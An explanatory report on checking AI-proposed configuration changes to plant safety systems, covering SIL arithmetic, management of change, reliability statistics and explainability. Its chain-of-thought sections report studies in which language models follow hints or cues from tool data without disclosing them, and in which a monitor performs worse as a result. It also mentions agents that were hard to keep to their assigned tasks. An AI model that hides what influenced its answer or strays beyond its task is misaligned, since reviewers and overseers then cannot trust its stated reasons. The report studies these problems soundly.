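# Understanding and checking AI decisions in safety-critical industrial control, and independent software that approves configuration changes

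## What is a safety system, and what counts as changing its configuration?

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations handle materials that can kill people when a process leaves its limits. These plants normally have two sets of automatic equipment. The control system keeps temperatures, pressures and levels near the values the operators want. The safety system has its own sensors, controller and valves, and brings the process to a safe state when a temperature, pressure or level passes a safe limit. The process industries formally call it a safety instrumented system.

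Engineers keep changing both kinds of equipment after installing them. A mistake in the safety system can stay hidden until the plant needs that system, so plants require a review before anyone alters it. AI systems, many of them large language models (programs trained on text that can also write commands and code), now propose actions and settings for industrial control. A person or a program must decide whether to accept a proposal that affects safety. One option is a validator, separate software that uses its own checks to accept, reject or escalate a proposal. Most experiments so far concern operating actions that an AI proposes for the control system, rather than changes to certified safety systems, which are a different and harder problem.

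### Layers of protection

Plant designers use several layers of safeguards because they do not trust any single one. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists the layers from the inside out: the design of the process, the control system and the operators who intervene through it, automated shutdown by the safety system, relief valves and rupture discs, dikes that hold a spill, and the emergency response of the plant and its neighbours. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, has a similar diagram, which Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces. Safety systems appear in it twice, to prevent an accident (emergency shutdown) and to limit the harm from one (fire and gas detection).

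A pressure trip in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) shows how two of these layers fit together. The paper simulates a heated reactor that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen at 3.0 bar. The control system holds that pressure by opening and closing a hydrogen vent, and an operator may set the target anywhere between 2.5 and 3.4 bar. If the pressure still reaches 4.00 bar, the safety system cuts the heating and fully opens both the vent and a separate blowdown valve. It keeps them open until the pressure has fallen below 3.80 bar and someone requests a reset. At 4.35 bar, a second protective task cuts the feed to 40% and stops the plant. Engineers call each of these tasks a safety function. The arrangement is typical, although the limits are specific to the simulation and don't come from a hazard study.

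In a real plant, the trip is a chain of three parts. A sensor measures the pressure, a safety controller compares it with the limit, and a valve moves. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) shows these parts as input elements, logic solver and final elements. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends valves that go to the tripped position when they lose power or signal, for example by a spring, so that a broken wire stops the plant instead of disabling the trip without anyone noticing.

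One of the simulated faults shows why the safety system needs its own sensor. The control system's pressure reading drops 1.2 bar below the true pressure. The controller keeps the reading at 3.0 bar, which would put the reactor at 4.2 bar, but the trip still acts because it does not use that reading. The two systems are not fully separate, though, because both use the same hydrogen vent, so a blocked vent impairs both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two supposedly separate safeguards. Here it is only partial, because the trip can still cut the heating and open the blowdown valve.

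### Safety integrity levels and systematic failure

How much a plant may rely on a safety function depends on the function's safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 defined in IEC 61508, the parent standard of IEC 61511. For a function that acts rarely, the grade is based on the probability that it fails when the plant needs it. For a function needed more than once a year, the threshold HSE uses, the grade is based on dangerous failures per hour. BOC's *Process safety SIL based systems* gives the ranges for each grade.

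| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The grade covers the whole function, including anyone who must act for it to work. For comparison, HSE estimates that an operator typically fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, or 1 time in 100 with exceptional care.

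For a single device with hidden faults, a common approximation is PFD ≈ λT/2, where PFD is the probability of failure on demand, λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. With one such failure per hundred years and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.005, which is within SIL 2. Testing every four years raises it to 0.02, which is within SIL 1. If the protection layers are independent, the rate of unprotected events is the rate of demands multiplied by the PFD of each layer. HSE does not let a plant claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system, which is about one failure in eleven years. If every such failure drove the pressure up, a trip with a PFD of 0.005 would leave roughly one unprotected event in 2,300 years.

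All of this arithmetic concerns random hardware failures, in which parts wear out or break at unpredictable times. Redundant parts in parallel help with these. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or configuration, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If someone enters the trip limit as 40.0 bar instead of 4.00, the function will fail on every demand the reactor can produce, whatever its certified SIL, and three identical controllers would all apply the same wrong number. HSE relies on a managed life cycle, from specification to modification, and on diversity between systems to guard against systematic failures.

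Mistakes of this second kind are common in the limited accident record. HSE analysed 34 control-system incidents, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes: inadequate specification in 44%, changes after commissioning (when the system was already in service) in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. The sample is small, and the analysis in HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is unchanged from 1995, so the percentages are weak evidence of today's rates. HSE maintains that the lessons still hold.

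### What a configuration contains

The configuration is everything that determines how the installed system behaves: logic, trip limits, delays, voting rules, signal assignments, bypasses and software versions. Many edits change only one number or one line, but the size of an edit is almost no guide to the size of its effect. Some invented edits to the earlier example, the reactor trip at 4.00 bar, illustrate this.

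Raising the trip limit to 4.30 bar leaves only 0.05 bar before the second safety function stops the plant. Lowering it to 3.50 bar may cause trips during harmless disturbances.

A filter smooths a noisy signal but also delays it. When pressure rises steadily, a simple first-order filter eventually reads low by the rate of rise times its time constant. At 0.1 bar per minute, a 30-second filter reads 0.05 bar low. With a five-minute filter, the true pressure is near 4.5 bar when the filtered reading reaches the trip limit of 4.00 bar, even though the limit itself has not changed.

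Voting rules set how many sensors must agree to trigger a trip. Suppose the trip has three sensors that fail independently, each with a 1% chance of failing to respond. If any two can trigger the trip, the probability that the sensors fail as a group is about 0.0003. If the rule is changed so that all three must agree, the probability rises to about 0.03, a hundred times higher. For the sensors alone, that is a fall from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 1 range. The change is attractive because two simultaneous false alarms would no longer stop production.

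Signal assignment tells the controller which input belongs to which measurement. The simulated plant also has a distillation column that runs at 1.0 bar and shuts down at 1.35 bar. If the column's pressure is assigned to the reactor trip, the trip will never activate, because that pressure never reaches 4.00 bar. A careful engineer who read the logic and the limit would find nothing wrong with either. The same sort of error can occur in the sensor itself, and HSE warns of accidental re-ranging of programmable instruments during maintenance. If a sensor scaled for 0 to 5 bar is re-ranged to 0 to 10 bar while the controller still assumes the old scale, the controller reads half the true pressure and trips at 8 bar instead of 4.

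A bypass, or override, stops a safety function from acting so that technicians can test or repair equipment. If it is left in place afterwards, the function stays disabled, so HSE expects procedures for authorising, recording, reviewing and resetting overrides.

### Configuration signatures

Safety controllers help engineers notice such edits by computing a configuration signature, a short checksum that changes when the configuration changes. Emerson, which makes safety controllers, describes a scheme in which the controller generates a 32-bit number for the whole configuration each time an engineer loads one. It also generates separate numbers for each software module and for the input and output settings. If the overall number has changed since the last load, the engineer checks the others to find the part that changed. An optional audit tool records who made the change and when, and compares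 the versions line by line.

The benefit is less repeated testing. Rockwell Automation's *Validate the Project* tells users upgrading a validated system to remove and regenerate the signature, and to check a signature report to see which safety elements need retesting.

A signature can show that a configuration has changed, but not whether it is safe. Moving the limit from 4.00 to 3.90 bar produces a new number, and so does moving it to 40.0 bar. If the limit was wrong from the start, the signature stays the same until someone edits the configuration. A checksum over the controller's configuration also does not cover settings stored elsewhere, such as the range inside a pressure sensor. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an accidental edit will almost always change it, but this type of checksum does not protect against deliberate forgery. Rockwell still requires engineers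 to operate the real sensors and valves by hand, because no other test shows that the wiring is right.

### Management of change

A plant judges a change through management of change, the procedure by which it reviews, approves, tests and records a modification before it takes effect. The duty to have this procedure comes partly from law. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* lists software and control systems within its scope, alongside equipment, procedures and staff. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, counts changes to operating parameters and control-room settings as technical changes. The usual exception is replacement in kind, or like for like, which appears in both the American regulation and the safety-system standard quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*. This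 exception covers a new sensor of the same type with the same settings, but not a new trip limit.

Say an engineer wants to raise the reactor's limit from 4.00 to 4.20 bar because the trip fires too often. The engineer first writes down the change and the technical reason for it. Specialists then review it, and under HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* they must leave a traceable record of how it affects process conditions, operating methods, engineering and safety. The risk assessment that follows must consider the whole plant, because a change can do harm far from where it was made. A competent person decides how deep a hazard study the change needs, and a competent senior person authorises the change. Engineers wait for this authorisation before they load the new limit. They then test the function against the safety requirements specification (the document that states what each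 safety function must do, at what limit, how fast and how reliably) and update the records and operating instructions. HSE's scheme of hazard studies ends with an audit after a few months of operation.

The standard example of what happens without this procedure is the explosion that destroyed a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough on 1 June 1974, killing 28 people. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the court of inquiry, traces the cause to a repair two months earlier. The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through six reactors in a row. On 27 March staff found the fifth one leaking from a crack. At a meeting the next morning, they decided to take it out and join the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, which was ready by the evening of 29 March. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the managers at the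 meeting treated the job as routine plumbing.

They did check that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would withstand the pressure. But the two reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe had to have bends, and it hung between two flexible bellows. The pressure therefore pushed sideways on the bellows, which were not designed for that. Nobody calculated this force or consulted the bellows maker's guide, and the only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. On 1 June the pressure and temperature rose somewhat above any previous level in the pipe, though no higher than careful operators might allow, and the assembly gave way.

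The court concluded that a plant must design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2004) draws a further rule from the accident, that temporary changes need as rigorous a review as permanent ones. Its British counterpart (IChemE, 2024) adds that the procedure works only if the organisation has people competent to review the change. The two correct calculations are perhaps the most troubling detail for anyone who wants software to do the reviewing, because they were correct only for a straight pipe.

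The change at Flixborough was to pipework, but the inquiry also found a weakness in a protective setting. An automatic device flooded the reactors with nitrogen if the oxygen level rose too high or the nitrogen reserve ran low. Anyone in the control room could disable it by setting one timer to zero, though this played no part in the explosion.

### Where AI enters

AI can enter such a plant in four places, and they differ in how close they come to the safety system.

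The first is advice to operators. When parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, HSE guidance described expert systems, an older kind of AI than today's language models, as normally tools for operator support. HSE regarded using them to control a process directly as novel.

A second role is to change operating targets. In OperAItor, language-model agents respond to faults by starting a standby pump, reducing production or moving a pressure target within its permitted range. They cannot alter a trip limit or suppress a trip. Commands follow a fixed order. The control system makes a request, the agent may modify it, and the safety system overrides both if a limit has been crossed. The equipment then responds as far as its condition allows. A bad decision by the agent can still cause a shutdown or place more demands on the safety system than its designers expected, but it does not change the safety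 configuration.

AI can also write control logic. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three agents built and installed the program for a small sorting workstation with a conveyor, a camera and a robot arm. The program sorted blocks, but the trials showed that it was hard to trace why the agents had made a design decision, to keep them to their assigned tasks, and to verify physical behaviour. Any of these problems would be a strong reason against using the same method for a safety function.

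The fourth place is the safety system itself, where an AI would propose a new limit, delay or voting rule. Myklebust and colleagues come closest to this use, but the assistants they suggest would compare past hazard analyses, classify failures or turn the safety requirements specification into machine-readable data. They foresee AI inside a safety function only "in rare cases", with extra life-cycle steps that existing functional safety standards do not cover.

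These sources are thin evidence of what plants use in 2026. Operator advice is the only use supported by a regulator's account of normal practice, and that account is old and concerns expert systems. OperAItor is a simulation, the sorting workstation is a laboratory rig, and the slides by Myklebust and colleagues are an outlook from 2024. None of these is a survey of working plants, so it is unknown how many plants, if any, already let AI set targets or write control code.

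Safety engineers will also misread the word "validator" in the AI papers. Vyas and Mercangöz use it for software that checks an agent's action, whether by fixed rules, by a digital twin (a simulation of the plant, started from its current state) or by asking another language model. In safety engineering, checking a result against its specification is verification. Validation comes later and establishes whether the finished system meets the real safety need. For this, IEC 61511, as Emerson quotes it, requires inspection and testing of the installed and commissioned system. A program that compares a proposed trip limit with a list of permitted values therefore performs verification, even if it is called a validator. It does not test the installed equipment or check whether the permitted values are right.

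## Why must a safety system's decisions be understandable and checkable at all times?

Only someone who can follow the safety system's logic can judge whether a permitted value is right for the hazard. Safety engineers want the system to be comprehensible, meaning that a competent person can follow why it decided as it did, and verifiable, meaning that someone other than its maker can establish whether it meets a stated requirement.

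A system can be checkable without being understandable, or the reverse. For example, a small neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on data, with no written rules) might read two sensors and keep no memory. If each sensor has 4,096 possible readings, a computer can try all 16.8 million combinations and confirm that the network trips wherever it should, although nobody can follow how it decides. The instruction "trip when the pressure becomes dangerous" is easy to understand but impossible to test. Many real safety functions also have filters and delays, so their output depends on earlier readings too, and there are soon too many possible histories to try. A checker then has to reason about the logic, which requires being able to read it.

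*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes the traditional safety argument as proof that a system behaves deterministically and safely across all its functions. It warns that AI methods may produce algorithms that people cannot follow, which leaves a gap that other safety arguments have to fill.

### Finding mistakes before a demand does

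If, as before, a control-system failure drives the simulated reactor's pressure up once in eleven years, a trip limit of 40.0 bar instead of 4.00 would stay hidden for about eleven years, until the trip failed to prevent an accident. An engineer would find the mistake in a minute by comparing the limit with the safety requirements specification. Feeding a rising signal into the sensor input would also reveal it, but this would take a technician an afternoon and would work only if the technician knew at what pressure the trip should act.

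Software faults can cause errors even more rarely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also explain why overload tests help so little with software. An engineer can infer that a beam will hold under its normal load if it holds under a heavier one. Software usually doesn't allow this inference, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of one thing.

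Testing finds faults, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini compared total test time with the estimated mean time to the next failure for one command and control system. After 40 failures, total test time was 22 times that mean, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers first find and remove the faults that cause failures most often, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and each repair improves reliability less.

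It is less certain how well inspection works by comparison. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The preference for inspection therefore rests mainly on logic. The cause of a systematic failure is in the configuration from the moment the mistake is made, and a reader can find it at any time after that, whereas it shows up in operation only when the triggering conditions occur. Inadequate specification was also the most common primary cause in HSE's 34 incidents, and testing against a specification cannot reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

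### One version, one body of evidence

Safety evidence describes a system as it was when somebody examined it. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) say that the software version, the hardware and the pattern of use must stay fixed for a test record to keep its value. After any change to the software, the record must start again unless the engineers can justify why the earlier data still hold. That justification is easier to make for a readable system, because someone must read both versions and show that the change does not affect the tested behaviour.

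Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, describe two cases in which earlier evidence stopped applying. NATS, the British air traffic control company, ran a main flight server and a standby with identical software. Recent changes had exposed an existing fault. When an action triggered it, the main server shut down, then the standby, and the outage affected up to 1,900 flights. In the Ariane 5 rocket, two navigation units with identical software shut down one after the other because of the same numeric overflow, which led to the loss of the launcher. Daniels and Tudor connect that accident to a small change in the pattern of use between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, so evidence can stop applying even when nobody has edited the software.

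A plant can identify the version of its safety configuration by the configuration signature. An AI component has more parts to track. The IET guidance extends configuration control to data, algorithm development, third-party libraries and AI tools, any of which can change what the component does.

### Restarting the plant and reconstructing the event

Reviewers usually have days or weeks during design and modification to work out what a system will do. An operator whose reactor has just tripped has the same need to understand the system but much less time. In the simulated plant, what the operator should do before requesting a reset depends on why the reactor tripped. If the hydrogen vent is blocked, a restart will send the pressure straight back up with one relief route unavailable. If a sensor has drifted, the process was healthy and the sensor needs repair. If a change made the day before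 moved the trip limit to 3.30 bar, the equipment is sound, but the reactor will trip again whenever an operator sets a pressure target near the top of the permitted range.

An ordinary trip leaves a record of the reading, the limit it crossed and the time, which is usually enough to start narrowing down its possible causes. If a neural network combined forty readings into one decision, there would be no single limit to check. The operator would have to restart the plant without being able to check why it tripped, or keep it shut down.

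After a failure, investigators must establish which version of the software ran, what inputs it read and which step produced the output, and ideally reproduce the failure. They can do this with ordinary software because it does the same thing under exactly the same conditions. *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* (2021), a KANBrief article on workplace safety and standards, reported that designers of the more complex AI systems had been unable to explain satisfactorily, even after the event, why their systems had behaved as they did. Laws that require AI systems to keep logs help with part of this, but a log of inputs and outputs doesn't record why the inputs led to the outputs.

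"At all times" therefore means that the assessor at the design stage, the operator on shift, the reviewer of a modification and the investigator after an incident must all be able to understand and check the system's decisions. If only the designers understand the system, and only while they still remember it, the operator, reviewer and investigator cannot do this.

### Can a long record replace understanding?

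Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A plant could likewise trust an opaque safety system once it has worked for long enough, but it would have to determine how long that is.

Suppose a safety function fails on a fraction p of demands, and the demands are independent. The chance that it handles n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, an assessor needs enough demands that a function as bad as p would get through them all only 5% of the time:

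(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand demands therefore takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, or 4,600 at 99% confidence. For equipment that works continuously and fails at a rate λ, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), so by the same reasoning it must run for t ≈ 3/λ hours without a failure. Showing a rate below 1 in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. An advisory annex of IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, applies this arithmetic to the strict end of each SIL range.

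| SIL | Demands without failure (95% confidence) | Hours without failure (95% confidence) | The same hours in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give 300 million hours for SIL 4, a tenth of the annex's figure. They consider even that hard to accumulate in practice, and conclude that assessors have to analyse the AI model itself. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a still harder case from aviation, a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the first failure would take over a million years on average to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000.

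Two shortcuts help to some extent. The first is to pool the operating hours of identical controllers, since a thousand of them collect 30 million hours in under four years. But they share only the maker's hardware and built-in software. Each plant has its own configuration, so the pooled hours give no evidence on whether this plant's limit is set to 4.00 or 40.0 bar. Daniels and Tudor also object to pooling on principle, because a million copies that each run for an hour give no assurance that any of them will run for two.

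Simulated demands are the more promising shortcut. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could show that a system with one input a month met even their aviation target. They excluded such slow systems from their study, but a trip that acts only once in several years resembles them. If each simulated pressure rise takes ten minutes, 3,000 of them take about three weeks. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They thought the doubt now lay in the test equipment and the oracle, the program that decides whether each response was correct. If the oracle takes its expected limit from the same file that contains the 40.0, all 3,000 tests will pass even if that limit is wrong.

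The assumption that tests are independent is another weak point. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, and another that mishandles 29 February and runs for 35,040 hours before failing. Repeating similar demands would not expose either fault in time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a partial remedy by letting assessors include any doubt about independence in the calculation and see how much it lowers their confidence.

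When an Airbus A330 landed at Taipei in June 2020, all three primary flight control computers failed almost together at touchdown. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew stopped it with manual braking about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other event of this type. That is a very low failure rate, but software with such a record can still have a fault that remains in every copy.

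Littlewood and Strigini calculate something closer to what a plant manager wants to know, which is how likely a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing is to run for another t hours without failing. If an observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the probability is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. For a 95% chance of getting through the next year, it must already have run for nineteen years without failing.

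They apply similar reasoning to a development method whose n products have all been good. An observer with no prior knowledge should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next product being good. The same formula applies to an AI that has proposed only safe changes. After 50 safe changes, the chance that the next one is unsafe is still about 2%, and it takes 998 in a row to reduce that to one in a thousand. These estimates are probably optimistic, since they assume that the next change resembles the earlier ones.

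Long operating experience can support modest claims about the reliability of a single unchanged system. Daniels and Tudor think such statistics overstate software reliability, while Littlewood and Strigini defend them. Neither side would accept a good record alone as proof of a very low failure probability.

### What a change does to the record

All those demands and hours apply only to one configuration. Models that predict reliability from test failures usually assume that each repair works. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. The only way they saw to become confident that a repair had done no harm was to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing a failure from the repair. Some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make the system worse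 as better.

Butler and Finelli showed that testing and repairing a program until it meets the aviation target can take too long even if every repair succeeds. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If this rate of improvement continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would alone take about 340,000 years of testing.

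Both papers are about repairs to faulty code. Changing a trip limit is simpler, at least when people can read the logic. If one line compares the pressure with the limit, an engineer can show that moving the limit from 4.00 to 4.20 bar leaves the sensor handling, the voting and the valve commands unchanged. Many of the earlier test results then still apply, and new tests can concentrate on the limit. If a neural network is retrained to trip at 4.20 bar, all its internal numbers may change, and nobody can tell which of the 3,000 earlier results still apply.

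A change to a system need not set the count back to zero. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use the failure history of an old system to assess a replacement that its makers believe to be better. Their approach is Bayesian, so an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. It is also conservative. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method uses the starting distribution least favourable to the system among all those that fit these beliefs.

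*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses an example to show how much old evidence can be worth. A self-driving vehicle moves to an area with fewer adverse scenarios, 9% instead of 14%. The assessor starts with a confidence of 0.8. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, confidence rises to 0.844 with no earlier record, or to about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area. More old scenarios beyond that add almost nothing. This limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including the belief that the new area is no worse than the old one.

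As the statisticians argue, old evidence keeps some value after a change, but relying on it requires grounds for believing that the change did no harm. For a safety function, those grounds come largely from reading what changed. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that conclusions from testing depend on prior belief in the same way. To believe after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours, an observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

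*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a way to build up such beliefs in stages. An assessor who gives software a certain probability of having no faults can give it at least that probability of never failing. For a new aircraft type, this belief and the test flights need only support operating a small fleet for the first six months, and that operation then provides evidence for the next stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews similar schemes for self-driving vehicles. This approach is poorly suited to a trip system, because six months of normal running will probably place no demand on it.

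### Readable rules and explained networks

An explanation from the AI might supply the understanding that a long record can't. Whether it does depends largely on how the explanation relates to whatever makes the decision. A readable rule, such as "trip if two of three pressures stay above 4.00 bar for two seconds", is both the explanation and the mechanism. An after-the-fact explanation of a neural network is a separate account that another program derives from the network's inputs, outputs or internal values. A language model's stated reasoning is text that the model generates before giving its answer.

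Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes the best-known case for readable models. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, people could use it in the model's place. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users cannot tell which. Rudin also disputed that opaque models are more accurate, arguing that readable models often do about as well on structured data with meaningful variables. Pressures, temperatures and flows are largely data of this kind, but camera images are not.

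The first problem she raises is worse when events are rare. Suppose a network trips in 1% of the situations in a test set, and a program looks for a simple rule that imitates it. The rule "never trip" agrees with the network 99% of the time. That high score would hide the fact that the rule misses every trip, which makes it worthless as an explanation of a safety function.

Readable rules have limits too. The rule with the 40.0 bar limit is readable but wrong, and a thousand short rules that interact may be as hard to follow as a network. But a reviewer who finds a mistake in a readable rule has found it in the logic the system will execute.

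After-the-fact explanation can help engineers find faults in networks they already use, for example to predict a temperature or flag a worn pump. If an explanation tool shows that a network meant to watch the reactor responds mainly to the distillation column's pressure, the signals may have been swapped. An engineer can test this by changing only the column's pressure in a simulation, so the explanation only has to point to something worth checking. But when the tool finds nothing odd, the engineer learns little, because the tool may have missed a fault.

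*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this kind of check to evaluate explanations of language models' behaviour. Its counterfactual experiments change the circumstances and test whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, gave no improvement in this evaluation, and a rerun on a small model with its reasoning switched on had the same result. The finding is specific to language models and those tools, but it is a reason not to assume that access to a model's internals yields better explanations.

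### What a language model's stated reasoning reveals

Many recent language models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A reviewer could read it much as they would read an engineer's justification for a change. Researchers call the passage faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

Experimenters usually add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning shows it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. It then gets the same question with the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a randomly chosen option other than its first answer. The experimenters examine the reasoning only when the model switches to the suggested option, because in those cases the hint evidently changed the answer.

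A language model's written explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that models trained to reason mention their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study with rates as low as 25% for some types of hint. It also reports a keyword count in which models acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of their reasoning passages but only 28.6% of their final answers. A plant that stored only the answers would lose most of those acknowledgements. The rates vary so much with the model, the hint and the counting method that no single figure describes all language models. Reasoning models do better than others, according to the survey of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026).

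*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests 15 models using 5,100 samples that vary whether a cue about someone's preference appears in the user's message or in data returned by a software tool, and whether the cue is explicit or must be inferred. When the cue came through a tool, all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they would follow it, and they more often followed it without mentioning it. Changing the prompt did not reliably close the gap, and more reasoning effort helped consistently in only one family of models. In a separate test, a program that monitored the transcripts did worse in the conditions where models followed more cues silently. An AI in a plant would read nearly everything through tools, including alarm lists, maintenance records and sensor histories. A remark about production targets in one of those records could influence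 a trip limit the AI proposes without appearing in its reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a good objection to these experiments. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so searching for certain words can mislead. That may well be right, but a reviewer still needs to know about the factor that the text leaves out. *Lie to Me* describes research that treats revealing such factors as a separate quality, called monitorability. That research found models whose reasoning appears faithful but is hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

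The tasks may also be so easy that the written reasoning matters little, since a model can follow a hint without any reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests whether the written reasoning constrains the answer. It inserts errors into the reasoning, checks whether the continuation follows them, and links the result to the difficulty of the task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* likewise warns that its results may differ for tasks that need many dependent steps. Calculating how far the pressure rises while a valve closes is such a task. The written steps may well affect the result, and an engineer can check them even if they don't.

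Even without a planted hint, a model may answer yes both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?", according to work cited in *Would this change your answer?*. The paper's own experiments also found reasoning that omitted important parts of the decision.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers less faithful to the stated reasoning tended to come with more uncertainty, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. But faithfulness had no consistently clear link with whether the answer was correct. A proposed limit can be right even if the stated reasons are not the real ones, or wrong even if they are. None of these experiments used plant data or safety configurations, so their figures do not carry over. A reviewer in a plant still faces the same two questions, whether the stated reasons are the real ones and whether the answer is right.

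### What each explanation can support

Suppose an AI proposes to raise the reactor's trip limit from 4.00 to 4.20 bar. It gives two reasons: the trip fired falsely six times last year, and the new limit would still be 0.15 bar below the second safety function, which acts at 4.35 bar. A reviewer can count the false trips in the plant's log and do the subtraction. Both checks work whether or not those reasons led to the proposal. Good stated reasons save the reviewer time by listing claims to check, but they can't show that the list is complete or that nothing else influenced the number. Here, they omit how far the pressure overshoots while the valves move. For this reason, some validator designs exclude the AI's own statements from the evidence used for decisions.

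An after-the-fact explanation of a neural network's decision can raise a suspicion to test, such as that the network depends on the wrong sensor. It cannot establish that the network is fit to act as a safety function.

A readable rule can be part of the safety evidence because the reviewer reads the same rule that will run. It still needs to be compared with the hazard and tested on the installed equipment.

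The system that proposes a change therefore does not have to be understandable. The change from 4.00 to 4.20 bar alters one number in logic that people can follow, so a reviewer can judge it without knowing how the proposal was produced. An opaque model inside the safety function would be a problem, because the operator on duty and anyone investigating later would see its decision but not the reasons for it.

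## What do safety standards and laws require?

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 do not distinguish between changes suggested by an engineer and those suggested by an AI. The duties they set depend on what a change could do to a safety function. Their current editions, from 2010 and 2016, predate today's language models. IEC 61508 is mainly for companies that make safety equipment, and IEC 61511 is for the plants that use it. Neither is a law, but regulators often treat them as the measure of good practice.

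### Duties after a modification

*Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university text by Lundteigen, says the main aim of reviewing a change is to find any reason not to make it. Firmware upgrades and new test intervals need this review too. Even if the reviewers find no objection, the change often has to go back to an earlier phase of the safety life cycle. A new trip limit, for example, may require revising the hazard and risk assessment.

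IEC 61508-3, the part on software, lists the measures for a modification, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) presents row by row. Engineers begin with an impact analysis to work out what the change affects. They re-verify the changed software module and any other module it affects. They then either revalidate the complete system or repeat earlier tests to confirm that what worked before still works (regression validation). They also control versions and trace each modification back to a safety requirement.

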